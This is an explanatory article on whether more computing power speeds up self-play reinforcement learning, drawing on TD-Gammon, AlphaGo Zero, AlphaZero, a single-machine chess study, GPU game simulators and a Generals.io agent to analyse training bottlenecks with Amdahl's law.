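# Does more computing power speed up learning by self-play?

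## What self-play is and how its speed is measured

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, without a teacher who supplies the right answers. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the basic arrangement, in which the learner observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that rates how good or bad the action was. In a board game the reward usually comes only at the end, as a win or a loss, so the learner has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit or blame.

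The environment is whatever takes the players' moves and returns the next situation and the result. It can be the physical world, a video game or, for most board games, a short piece of code. Tesauro noted that board games suit research on learning partly because a programmer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the final result.

Tesauro's program TD-Gammon was the early success of self-play. A neural network, which is a large formula whose numerical weights change during training, estimated the expected outcome of a backgammon position. The program played both sides, using the network to score every legal move and then playing the best one. After each move, a learning rule adjusted the weights to bring the estimate for the previous position closer to the estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it brought the last estimate closer to the actual result. The weights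 started out random, and the program played so badly that some early games lasted several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a network whose only input was the number of checkers at each location played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from recorded expert games. Later versions added hand-crafted features to the input and a short search before each move. Version 2.1, the newest at the time of Tesauro's article, lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

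The question is easiest to ask about Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, a group of stones with no empty point next to it comes off the board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. These rules amount to a function that takes a position and a move and returns either the next position or a signal that the game is over. The position has to include some history, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board. Neither the material of the board nor the speed of the players' hands affects what follows from a move, so a game in a computer's memory is the same as a game on a wooden board.

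When the environment is pure computation, as in Go, a computer twice as fast can play twice as many games in an hour, and a thousand computers can play a thousand times as many. Cars and robots are different, because physical events can't be sped up and a simulator only approximates them. Even for Go, whether more hardware can make learning faster without limit depends on what has to happen between playing games and getting better at them.

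### The AlphaZero cycle

The standard method comes from the company DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, a simpler version of the method applied to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

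The central component is the policy and value network, which takes a position and returns a probability for every move, written p, and a prediction v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights are random at the start, so both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which examines possible continuations, guided by the network. Each continuation counts as one visit, and AlphaZero used 800 visits per move during training. A visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. At each step, the program chooses the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average predicted result of the continuations already examined after that move, and a bonus that is large for moves the network rates as likely and shrinks as the move receives more visits. When the visit reaches a position not yet in the tree, the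 network evaluates it once, and the program adds the prediction to the averages along the path.

The search outputs a visit count for each move. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the positions it led to kept turning out well, so 320 of the 800 visits went through it. The search then gives the move a probability of 40%. Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaGo Zero paper that the search probabilities usually pick out much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities. The method depends on this difference, because it lets the network learn from a player better than itself.

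The program draws a move from the search probabilities, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules give the result z. Every position of that game is now a training example with two targets, the search probabilities π and the result z. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network then guides the search in the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network was used for self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest weights.

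Thousands of games can run at the same time in this scheme, but a strong network cannot play any games until training has produced it. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the improvement in each round as small, so a run needs many rounds. AlphaGo Zero played its games in batches of 25,000, so a run of 4.9 million games takes about 196 batches. These must be played in order, however much hardware is available.

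### Strength on the Elo scale

Learning speed is strength gained per unit of something, and the usual unit of strength is the Elo point. Elo is a rating scale on which only differences matter. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. AlphaGo Zero, at the end of its longest training, had a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, had 4,858. The difference is 327, 10^(−327/400) is about 0.152, and 1/1.152 is about 0.87. The formula thus predicts 87 points for AlphaGo Zero from a match of 100 games, and the actual match ended 89–11. That is closer than one had a right to expect, since the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match gave each side two hours.

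A program's rating depends on its thinking time. When the network from the same AlphaGo Zero played its most probable move without any search, its rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower than with search. Because computation during play also adds strength, a fair comparison of two training runs has to hold it fixed. Ratings computed only from games between versions of one program also come out too high, which is why Silver and colleagues tied their scale to AlphaGo's matches against human professionals. Elo also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of strength, which fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

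### Three measures of learning speed

The first measure is strength per game played, usually called sample efficiency. The second is strength per unit of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The third is strength per hour of wall-clock time, or actual elapsed time. People who ask whether a faster computer learns faster generally mean the third, while researchers who call a method efficient may mean either of the first two.

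Programs can train on similar numbers of games but use very different amounts of computation. According to the MIT course page *TD-Gammon*, the backgammon program of that name trained on 1.5 million games, within a factor of about three of the number in AlphaGo Zero's first run. But each backgammon move in training took one pass through a tiny network for each of about 20 legal moves, while each Go move took about 1,600 passes through a network about 40 layers deep. AlphaGo Zero's training therefore used many orders of magnitude more computation.

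AlphaGo Zero is a good case for keeping the measures separate, partly because its two training runs are so often described as one timeline of 3, 21 and 40 days. Each run started from random weights. The first used a 20-block network (a block here is a pair of layers, apart from the single layer at the input) and produced 4.9 million games in about 3 days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours, and beat it 100–0 at 72 hours. The second used a 40-block network and produced 29 million games in about 40 days. The 21-day mark belongs to this longer run and is when, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Master.

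The networks' design allows a rough estimate of the training compute. Nearly every layer applies 256 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 256 weights, at all 361 points of the board, which takes about 213 million multiplications and as many additions per layer. The larger network has 78 such layers, so evaluating one position takes about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP. With 1,600 visits a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, a single game requires about 10^16 FLOP, and 29 million games require about 3 × 10^23. A game with the smaller network requires half as much. The updates to the network add well under 1% to either total.

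| Milestone | Network | Hours | Games | Training compute (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes AlphaGo Lee | 20 blocks | 36 | 2.5 million* | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| End of first run | 20 blocks | 72 | 4.9 million | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Overtakes AlphaGo Master | 40 blocks | 504 | 15 million* | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| End of second run | 40 blocks | 960 | 29 million | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

*Assuming a steady pace of play within each run.

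Over the last 19 days of its second run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly Master's level to 327 Elo points above it. That is about 0.7 points an hour, 24 points per million games, or 22 points per 10^22 FLOP. Within one run at a steady pace, each of these rates can be converted into the others, but a comparison between runs depends on which rate is used. The second run took 13 times as many hours as the first and 12 times as much computation, but only 6 times as many games, because the bigger network needed more computation for each game and the games were played more slowly. The second run therefore compares much better with the first when learning is measured per game than when it is measured per hour.

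The measures differ even more for AlphaZero. In Go, it overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours on thousands of specialised chips, while AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours, so AlphaZero learned four and a half times as fast by the clock. But Silver and colleagues report 21 million Go games in 34 hours of AlphaZero training. At a steady pace, that is about 4.9 million games in the first 8 hours, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero needed, so AlphaZero learned half as fast per game. It also used 800 visits per move instead of 1,600. If the two networks were the same size, each AlphaZero game took half the computation, and the two programs learned about equally fast per FLOP.

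Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because the method changed too. The Go board is symmetric, so AlphaGo Zero could rotate and reflect each position to get eight training examples. AlphaZero also had to play chess and shogi, so it dropped this step. That alone could explain a good part of why AlphaZero learned less from each game.

AlphaGo Zero took 0.4 seconds a move in self-play. At that pace, a game of 200 moves lasts 80 seconds, and 4.9 million games played one after another would take more than twelve years. The first run took three days, so about 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment. Suppose someone repeated this run on twice as many machines but kept the same number of visits, the same batches of games, and the same updates in the same order. The 4.9 million games would produce the same player using the same number of FLOP,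 so strength per game and strength per FLOP would not change. If every part of the cycle ran twice as fast, training would end after 36 hours and strength per hour would double. If only the playing sped up and the network updates took as long as before, the gain would be smaller.

The owner could also use the extra machines to improve the quality of the games. With 3,200 visits a move, the search would give the network better moves to imitate, and the network would probably gain more strength from each game. But each game would take twice the computation, so the machines would produce games no faster than the old hardware did. Learning per hour would speed up only to the extent that the network learned more from each game.

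## Where the time goes in one cycle of training

When extra hardware speeds up only part of the training cycle, the gain depends on how long the other parts take and which of them have to wait. DeepMind's papers list AlphaZero's chips but give little detail about how its stages were scheduled. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured many of the stages separately for an AlphaZero-style chess program trained on a single rented computer.

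The computer had eight RTX 4070 SUPER graphics cards, a consumer model, and 80 logical CPUs. Starting from random weights, the program played 3.25 million games in 2.5 days. The finished program reached about 3,250 Elo when it searched deeply before each move, on a scale tied to the chess engine Stockfish. Renting the computer cost $0.72 an hour, or $43.20 for the final run. This excludes the experiments Braun used to find the settings and the matches that measured the program's strength.

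Braun's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its experiments compare single runs, many of them short. This matters less for the speed measurements than for the strength measurements, because a rate of several hundred thousand evaluations per second stabilizes quickly, while two training runs with identical settings can end at different strengths by chance.

### One position's path through the cycle

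For every move in those games, the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, starts a search. On each of the search's hundreds of visits, it updates the board, lists the legal moves and encodes the new position as numbers. Braun wrote the whole loop in C++ because handling each visit in Python, a slower language, had left the graphics cards without enough work.

The visit then pauses while a graphics card (GPU) runs the network to evaluate the new position. Since the next visit depends on the result, a search that examines one continuation at a time has to wait for the GPU on every visit. A search can run several visits in parallel, but this somewhat reduces its quality.

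A GPU performs the same arithmetic on many inputs at once, so evaluating one position at a time would leave most of it idle. The program therefore collects positions from many games into a batch. Braun ran 32 player processes, four on each card, and each process kept 512 games going, for a total of 16,384 games. Each batch held up to 320 positions. A position may have to wait for a batch to form, but the CPU can prepare the next batch while the GPU works through the current one. Full batches alone don't keep the GPU busy. When Braun cut the processes from four per card to two, the batches stayed full but search throughput fell by 39%, because less of the CPU's work overlapped with the GPU's.

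Hardware handles some network sizes much more efficiently than others, so the time an evaluation takes doesn't depend only on the amount of arithmetic. Braun timed networks of the same depth but different widths, where the width is the number of values the network keeps for each square. The network of width 128 evaluated about 103,000 positions per second on one card. At width 120, with about 12% less arithmetic, the rate dropped to 93,000, and at width 136, with 13% more, it dropped to 60,000. Two training runs with equal training compute can therefore take quite different amounts of wall-clock time.

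The search used 300 visits per move early in the run and 600 by the end. When it finishes, the program has the search probabilities for the position and plays a move. The position can't be used for training until the game ends, because the other training target is the game's result. The average game lasted 104 moves, counting both sides. With 16,384 games in progress and about 15 finishing every second, an average game must have taken about 18 minutes. New weights came out every four and a half minutes on average, so about four new versions of the network appeared during a single game.

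Some of that time goes into games that are already decided. Players could resign lost positions, but Braun ran a fifth of the games to the end to estimate how often resigning would have given up a draw or a win.

After the game, other CPU processes convert it into training examples and write them to the replay buffer. In one measurement, this step could store 8,790 positions per second while only 1,365 arrived, so it caused no delay. Reading from the buffer was too slow at first. With 2.5 million examples spread over 5,000 small pieces, the program could read only 3,943 per second. Merging the pieces into 25 larger ones raised the rate to 32,579, which was 44% more than the trainer (the program that updates the weights) could use. At the old rate, the trainer would have received only about a sixth of the examples it could process, so faster GPUs would not have helped.

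The buffer's capacity grew in steps from 600,000 positions towards 20 million, and the positions drawn from it late in the run were about two hours old on average. The trainer drew 2,048 positions for each update. Each of the eight GPUs processed 256 of them, and the trainer combined the results into a single change to the weights. Updates must run one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. A block of 500 updates used 1,024,000 presentations, where a presentation is one use of a stored position in training.

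Braun limited how often the trainer could reuse its data. Each new position in the buffer allowed four presentations, so a block of 500 updates required 256,000 new positions. If the players hadn't supplied that many, the trainer waited. A faster trainer therefore finishes its block sooner and then waits longer for games. Without the limit, it would make more passes over the same games, and the network would fit old positions more closely.

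A looser limit would let the trainer do more work per game, but it's not clear that this helps. Braun tried 4, 6.25 and 8 presentations per new position in runs of about 90 minutes, and the programs were about equally strong despite the different numbers of updates. A difference could still appear later in a 60-hour run. Braun kept the limit at 4 to favour fresh positions.

In the last stage, the new weights go back to the players. The program copies the network, removes the parts used only in training, and loads the weights into a faster version that does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers. Doing this after every 100 updates took too much time, so Braun did it after every 500.

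This stage can also fail without any visible error. With one version of the conversion software, the new weights appeared to load, but the fast network's move probabilities no longer matched those of the trainer's network. Braun now compares the two networks on real positions after each conversion.

### AlphaZero's division of the hardware

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used separate chips for playing and training. They generated games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks) and trained the network on 64 second-generation TPUs, so almost 99% of the chips were used for playing. Self-play always used the network's latest weights, so it never had to wait for a batch of games or a test match to finish.

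The two generations of chip differ in speed, so chip counts are only a rough guide to the computation involved. The chess run's statistics allow a better estimate. AlphaZero played 44 million games in 9 hours and took 40 milliseconds for each move. If 5,000 chips each played one game at a time without a pause, they would make about 4 billion moves in that time, or 92 per game. That is a plausible length for a chess game, counting both sides' moves, so the chips were probably busy nearly all the time. At 800 visits a move, each game took about 74,000 network evaluations.

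Training used 700,000 updates with 4,096 positions each, which makes 2.9 billion positions counting repeats, or about 65 per game. Training on a position takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, because the trainer must also calculate how to change each weight. Training therefore took as much arithmetic as about 200 evaluations per game, compared with 74,000 for playing it. If all the chips had been identical, about 13 could have done the training while 5,000 played the games.

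AlphaZero also generated 92 positions per game but trained on only 65 presentations per game, so it used the average position less than once. Braun's trainer used each new position about four times. Braun had to reuse positions without the hardware that let DeepMind keep its training data fresh.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the peer-reviewed version of the same work, lists 16 training chips instead of 64. The number of player chips and the 9 hours of chess training are the same in both versions.

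The Go figures changed much more. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, pointed out that the training time had gone from 34 hours to 13 days and the number of games from 21 million to 140 million, and asked whether this was a typing error. The later text is at least consistent, since the time AlphaZero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee also rose, from 8 hours to 30. If the later figures are right, AlphaZero reached that point only slightly faster than AlphaGo Zero, which took 36 hours. Assuming a steady pace, it also needed about 13 million games to get there, roughly five times as many as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the earlier figures imply about twice as many. The later figures were peer-reviewed and deserve more weight, so AlphaZero's apparent advantage in learning speed mostly disappears.

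The longer Go run also suggests that the trainer had to wait for games. The trainer made about 22 updates per second in chess but only 0.6 in Go. A Go board has 361 points and a chessboard has 64 squares, so the same network needs about 5.6 times as much arithmetic for each Go position. Even so, the Go trainer did only about a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the chess trainer. It probably spent most of the 13 days waiting, because Go games were longer and each move took 200 milliseconds.

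### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave an argument in 1967 that limits what anyone can gain by speeding up one part of a job. Let p be the fraction of the original time that goes into the part that becomes faster, and let s be the factor by which it becomes faster. If everything else takes as long as before, then

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a training cycle lasts 100 seconds, with 70 seconds for playing games and 30 for updating the network and returning the weights. Then p is 0.7. Hardware that doubles the speed of play shortens the cycle to 65 seconds, a speedup of 1/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 1.54. If play becomes ten times as fast, the speedup is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. Even if the games took no time, the cycle would last 30 seconds, so the speedup cannot exceed about 3.33.

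This calculation assumes that the stages run one after another. If the players and trainer have separate machines and work at the same time, as in AlphaZero, a cycle lasts only as long as its slowest stage, which in the example is the 70 seconds of play. Doubling the speed of play then halves the cycle to 35 seconds. Once play takes less than 30 seconds, the trainer is the slowest stage, and adding player machines doesn't shorten the cycle unless the trainer also gets faster.

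Even a stage that needs little computation can limit the speed of the whole cycle if enough chips are working on the other stages. Updating the network took under 0.3% of the arithmetic in AlphaZero's chess run. If all the chips had been identical and each game had received the same amount of training, one training chip could have kept up with about 380 chips generating games. The other 4,600 would have produced more games than it could train on.

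### What sped up Braun's system

Braun's players and trainer shared eight GPUs. The two stages overlapped but slowed each other, so his system fits neither simple case. The experiments show how much speeding up one stage shortened the whole cycle.

Braun improved how the CPU sends positions to the GPU by reserving memory for the batches in advance, letting copying and computing overlap, and reducing the overhead of starting each piece of GPU work. In a test with all 32 player processes, search throughput rose 20.5%, from about 513,000 to 618,000 visits per second. The average batch grew from 141 positions to 222, and the players used the equivalent of 20 CPU cores instead of 53.

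When Braun restricted the computer to 24 CPU cores, the same change more than doubled throughput, from 215,000 to 496,000 visits per second. Before the change, the GPUs had been waiting for the CPU, and they waited longer with fewer cores. Faster GPUs would have done little to speed up the search.

Switching to 8-bit integers for faster arithmetic on the GPU also raised throughput by different amounts, 14.4% with the smaller network that played the early games and 39.1% with the larger one that replaced it. This is probably because a larger network spends a bigger share of the time on the GPU, which makes p in Amdahl's law larger.

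These gains are in search throughput. To see how more search affects the whole cycle, Braun varied how many of the 32 player processes kept playing while the trainer worked on a block. The cycle times are estimates from the measured rates, and the split between work and waiting follows from the 1,024,000 presentations in a block.

| Players active during training | Visits per second | Presentations per second | Trainer working | Trainer waiting | Estimated cycle |
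|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 506,000 | 21,500 | 48 s | 69 s | 117 s |
| 16 | 606,000 | 17,100 | 60 s | 53 s | 113 s |
| 32 | 742,000 | 9,200 | 111 s | 0 s | 111 s |

Going from 8 active players to 32 raised search throughput during training by 47%, but shortened the cycle by only about 5%. With 8 players, the trainer had most of the GPU capacity and finished its block in 48 seconds, then waited 69 seconds for enough new positions. With 32, the trainer had so little GPU capacity left that its own work filled the whole cycle.

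Training had probably also become the slowest stage. At 300 visits a move, the setting at the start of the run, 256,000 new positions take about 77 million visits. The 32 players would complete these in about 103 seconds, before the trainer finished its block at 111. Faster search would then not have shortened the cycle. Braun settled on 16 active players. He warns that measurements from the start of a run don't carry over to its later stages, because deeper searches and a larger network make the games need more computation relative to training.

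Braun also tried to shorten searches by adding a small learned component that stopped each one when further visits seemed unlikely to matter. He tested it in several runs that started from the same weights and stored positions. At its most aggressive setting, the component skipped about 14% of the visits, but the cycle became only about 3% faster.

If the trainer had spent the whole cycle waiting for search, 14% fewer visits would have made the cycle about 16% faster. By Amdahl's law, the actual speedup implies that the trainer could have been waiting for search during only about a fifth of the cycle. The rest of the search ran while the trainer was busy, so cutting it saved no time.

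The strength comparison found no clear difference. The ordinary program was 1.7 Elo points ahead of the one that stopped early at one setting and 4.2 points behind at the other, with standard errors of about 10 points in both cases. The test was too imprecise to detect the expected benefit of a 3% faster cycle, which Braun estimates at about one Elo point over three hours of training.

The same saving might have helped more in the final run. At the typical rates Braun reports, the trainer needed about 60 seconds per block with the smaller network and 91 with the larger one, while the average cycle lasted about 264 seconds. Training the current network therefore took a little over a quarter of the run. Some of the remaining time went to returning the weights and training a larger successor, but much of it probably went to waiting for games. How much a faster search helps therefore depends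 on the stage of the run, even on the same computer.

Two attempts to avoid repeated evaluations failed because there was little to reuse. Braun stored the network's outputs in case the same position came up again, but this happened in under 1% of lookups, and the games ran slightly faster without the store. He also merged positions that the search reached through different move orders. In chess, two identical-looking boards can differ in castling rights or in the history that determines a draw by repetition, so few such positions could safely share results. Merging avoided less than 0.2% of evaluations and made the search about 8% slower.

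Other savings damaged the training data. In one experiment, the network learned to predict how much search each position needed, so that the program could use fewer visits on easy positions. The resulting move probabilities were closer to those of a very deep search than when the same visits were divided equally. But programs trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable ones. Braun suggests that training on the easy positions, which got few visits, mostly repeated what the network had already learned. A scheme that mixed fast and full searches also failed.

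An earlier version of the system saved time by searching endgame positions less deeply and leaving them out of the main training data, so the network got little practice at turning winning positions into wins. Between 27% and 32% of games then reached the length limit, where the program had to use an estimate from a shallow search in place of a real result. At worst, more than a third of the new training positions carried such an estimate, and the errors made the next network even worse at finishing games. Braun restored the full search in endgames and added a separate full search at the length limit. The program recovered, but he had changed several other settings at about the same time, so he could not tell how much each change had contributed.

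## Games whose rules run as code

In Braun's chess program, the CPU applies the rules and the GPU runs the network, so every visit in the search requires passing data between them. A program can avoid this by running the rules on the GPU too. That works for many games because their rules can be written as arithmetic on a small array of numbers.

In tic-tac-toe, the board can be an array of nine numbers: 0 for an empty square, 1 for a cross and −1 for a nought. A move writes 1 or −1 into one place. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look for a winner. A conventional program starts at the latest move and scans outward in each direction. A GPU program keeps a fixed table of the eight possible lines (squares 0, 1 and 2, for example) and looks them all up in one operation. If the three numbers on a line add up to 3 or −3, someone has won. These instructions are the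 same for every position, so the program can stack 10,000 boards into one array and advance all the games together.

This uniformity requires every array to stay the same size throughout the game, so the program keeps a true-or-false entry for every move that could ever be legal, instead of a list of legal moves that grows and shrinks. Where a rule depends on a condition, the program usually computes both outcomes for every game and discards the one that doesn't apply. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) report an extreme case in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*. Their GPU version of Pokémon battles computes the effects of all 1,370 moves at every step, whichever ones the players choose.

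Karten and colleagues also timed three versions of the video game Pong, showing how much exchanging data between processors can slow a program. With random moves, the CPU versions in C and Rust ran at 60 million and 122 million steps per second, and the GPU version ran at 275 million. When a small neural network chose the moves, both CPU versions fell to 4.5 million steps per second, so the faster rules in Rust gave no advantage. The GPU version ran at 140 million. With the network's training included, the CPU versions ran at about 855,000 steps per second and the GPU version at 35.5 million, or 42 times as fast. The GPU version compiles the rules, the network and the loop around them into one program, so no data has to move between the processors.

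Other comparisons show smaller gaps. In *OCTAX*, Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) ran 8,192 copies of a Pong game for CHIP-8, a 1970s platform, on one consumer GPU and reached 350,000 steps per second. EnvPool, a fast CPU system, levelled off at about 25,000 steps per second on Atari's Pong. The two systems emulate different machines, so the GPU may not account for the whole difference. Both figures also exclude learning. When Radji and colleagues ran 24 training sessions at once on a different GPU, the combined speed was about 30,800 steps per second.

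A CPU environment can also be fast enough. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) runs JavaScript games on the CPU without a browser, which makes them 117 times as fast. Each game writes its picture straight into memory that the training program reads. On a machine with four H100 GPUs and 92 CPU cores, this was enough to train on about 1.07 million decisions per second. With a larger network, the rate fell to 0.35 million and hardly varied from game to game. Per CPU core, PlayTrain's copies of eight Atari games ran 12.6 times as fast as the standard Atari software. During training, the advantage shrank to 5.8 times because the training program couldn't keep up with the games.

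### The Generals.io simulator

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used a fast simulator to train a player stronger than the best humans at Generals.io, an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player starts with one cell, called the general, then builds up armies, spreads across the map and tries to capture the other player's general. Players see only their own cells and adjacent cells. Both move at the same time, and a turn lasts 0.5 seconds in the browser.

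An earlier simulator reached 8,800 frames (one game advanced by one turn) per second on a computer with 64 CPU threads. Straka and colleagues rewrote the rules as array operations in JAX, a library that compiles numerical code for GPUs and other processors. The new version reached 684,000 frames per second on the same CPU, 78 times as many. On one H200, a data-centre GPU, it peaked at 42.8 million, about 63 times the new CPU rate. Rewriting the rules therefore gave a slightly larger speedup than changing the hardware.

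The peak of 42.8 million turns per second comes from running 262,144 (2^18) games at once, which is about 163 turns per second for each game. The browser plays 2 turns per second, so each game runs at about 82 times its normal speed. This ratio is the speed factor, the number of seconds of game time that one copy plays per second of real time. The rest of the gain comes from the number of copies.

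| Games at once | Frames per second, all games | Turns per second, each game | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 64 | 757,000 | 11,800 | 5,900 |
| 1,024 | 8.8 million | 8,600 | 4,300 |
| 16,384 | 31.4 million | 1,900 | 960 |
| 262,144 | 42.8 million | 163 | 82 |

A single game alone on the GPU runs at 8,000 times browser speed but leaves most of the chip idle. Adding more copies, up to about a thousand, slows each game only slightly. Beyond that, the games increasingly compete for the same hardware. Going from 65,536 games to 262,144 raises the total speed by only 12%, and twice that many don't fit in the GPU's memory.

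A fast simulator is useful only if it follows the real game's rules. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked human games through theirs and compared every cell with the website's engine after each of 3.9 million turns. The owners and army sizes always matched, except that the website still added one turn of army income after the winning capture.

### What remained once the simulator was fast

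Straka and colleagues measured the simulator's peak speed of 42.8 million frames per second with random moves and no network. Their network has about 15 million weights and divides the board into 64 blocks of 3 by 3 cells. It applies nearly all its weights to each block, so evaluating one position takes about 2 billion arithmetic operations. The network must run once for each of the two players on every turn, so matching the simulator's peak speed would require about 1.7 × 10^17 operations per second, more than a hundred times what an H200 can do.

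The final training run played about 40 billion turns. At browser speed, one game at a time, that would take about 630 years. The simulator could play that many turns with random moves on one H200 in about 16 minutes. The training run took seven days on four H200s, about 2,600 times as much GPU time, and nearly all of that time went to choosing moves and learning from them.

The agent picks each move directly from the probabilities given by its policy and value network, without tree search. The network works from what a player can see and some memory of earlier turns. After a batch of play, the program estimates each move's advantage, which is how much better or worse the move turned out than the network had predicted. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The learning rule, PPO (proximal policy optimization), removes the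 incentive to change a move's probability by more than 20% in one round.

In each iteration of Straka and colleagues' training, each GPU played 512 games for 512 turns. This produced 262,144 frames and, because there were two players, twice as many training samples. At its measured speeds, the simulator would take roughly 0.03 to 0.1 seconds to run the rules for that many frames. The whole iteration took about 19.5 seconds when the network trained on every sample, so a faster simulator would have saved almost no time.

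Straka and colleagues instead reduced the computation needed for the updates. Many samples come from positions where the result is no longer in doubt, so their advantages are close to zero. The program ranks the samples by the absolute value of the advantage and trains only on the top part. They tested four settings for 24 hours each on one H200, with five runs per setting. The iteration times below are calculated from the number of iterations in a day, and the Elo values are averages with standard errors.

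| Samples kept | Iterations in 24 hours | Seconds per iteration | Elo after 24 hours | Elo at equal frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 9.1 | 1,991 ± 88 | 1,557 ± 236 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 12.6 | 1,956 ± 26 | 1,855 ± 65 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 16.0 | 1,898 ± 38 | 1,827 ± 46 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 19.5 | 1,748 ± 13 | 1,748 ± 13 |

Each extra quarter of the samples adds about 3.4 seconds to an iteration, so training on all of them takes nearly 14 seconds. Everything else takes just under 6 seconds, most of it probably spent running the network during play. By Amdahl's law, cutting the updates to a quarter should make an iteration about 2.1 times as fast, which matches the measured speedup.

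After 24 hours, the filtered runs were on average 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of the unfiltered ones. When Straka and colleagues compared the settings after the same number of frames, the differences in learning speed were within the noise. Filtering thus raised strength per hour without clearly changing strength per game. It also raised strength per unit of computation, because the filtered runs used far fewer operations on updates for each game.

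Results varied widely between runs at the 25% setting. After the same number of frames, three of its five runs were about 200 points ahead of the unfiltered average, while the other two had barely improved. Those two began to improve only after about 16 and 20 hours, and one of them still finished below every unfiltered run. Straka and colleagues used 25% for the final agent but don't claim it is the best setting. The evidence for filtering in general is stronger, since 13 of the 15 filtered runs finished above every unfiltered one.

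### Getting the first wins

The agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and no reward during the game. On a full-size map, the two generals start at least 17 steps apart. A network with random weights rarely finds and captures the opposing general, and a game that reaches 2,048 turns ends with a reward of 0 for both sides. The network would learn very little from millions of such games, however quickly the simulator played them.

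Straka and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets harder as the player improves. At first, the generals were only 2 to 6 steps apart, so that even clumsy play often ended in a capture. Once the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent making random moves, the distance increased, first to 4–8 steps, then to 6–13, 11–17 and finally the full-size range of 17–28. Someone had to notice that distance was the obstacle, and more hardware would not have helped with that.

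Another common remedy is to reward progress during the game. In a separate test with four runs per setting, Straka and colleagues gave some agents extra reward for having larger armies and more land than the opponent. These agents led those that learned only from wins and losses by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours and about 90 after 48 hours. Longer training seems to partly make up for the lack of extra reward. The final agent trained without that reward on roughly ten times as many frames as these runs. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage would shrink further with that much training, but they didn't test this.

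Using the average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations for matches, instead of the latest weights, also made it stronger without extra games. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged version was 65 Elo points stronger on average, though the gap had narrowed to 32 points by iteration 39,000.

After seven days of training, the agent played on the public one-against-one ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. It ran on a laptop without a GPU and took about 32 milliseconds per turn, within the half second the game allows.

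Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from nearly 174,000 ladder games, and the agent came first under every method they tried. Under the Elo setting that gives most weight to recent games, there was still a 25% chance that some other player was at least as highly rated. The agent's long records against the two top humans are stronger evidence.

### Making other games fast

The Generals.io simulator covers only one game. Todd and colleagues developed Ludax, a language for describing two-player board games without hidden information in which players place, move and capture pieces. A rule such as "four stones in a row wins" takes one short line. The compiler turns each small part of a description into a GPU function and combines these functions into larger ones, so a new game needs no new GPU code unless it has a mechanic the language lacks.

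Todd and colleagues compared the speed of Ludax on ten games with that of Ludii, an established game system that runs on the CPU. When Ludii had to supply the fixed-size arrays that neural networks require, Ludax was between about 3 times (English draughts) and 450 times (Hex) as fast. These measurements used random moves.

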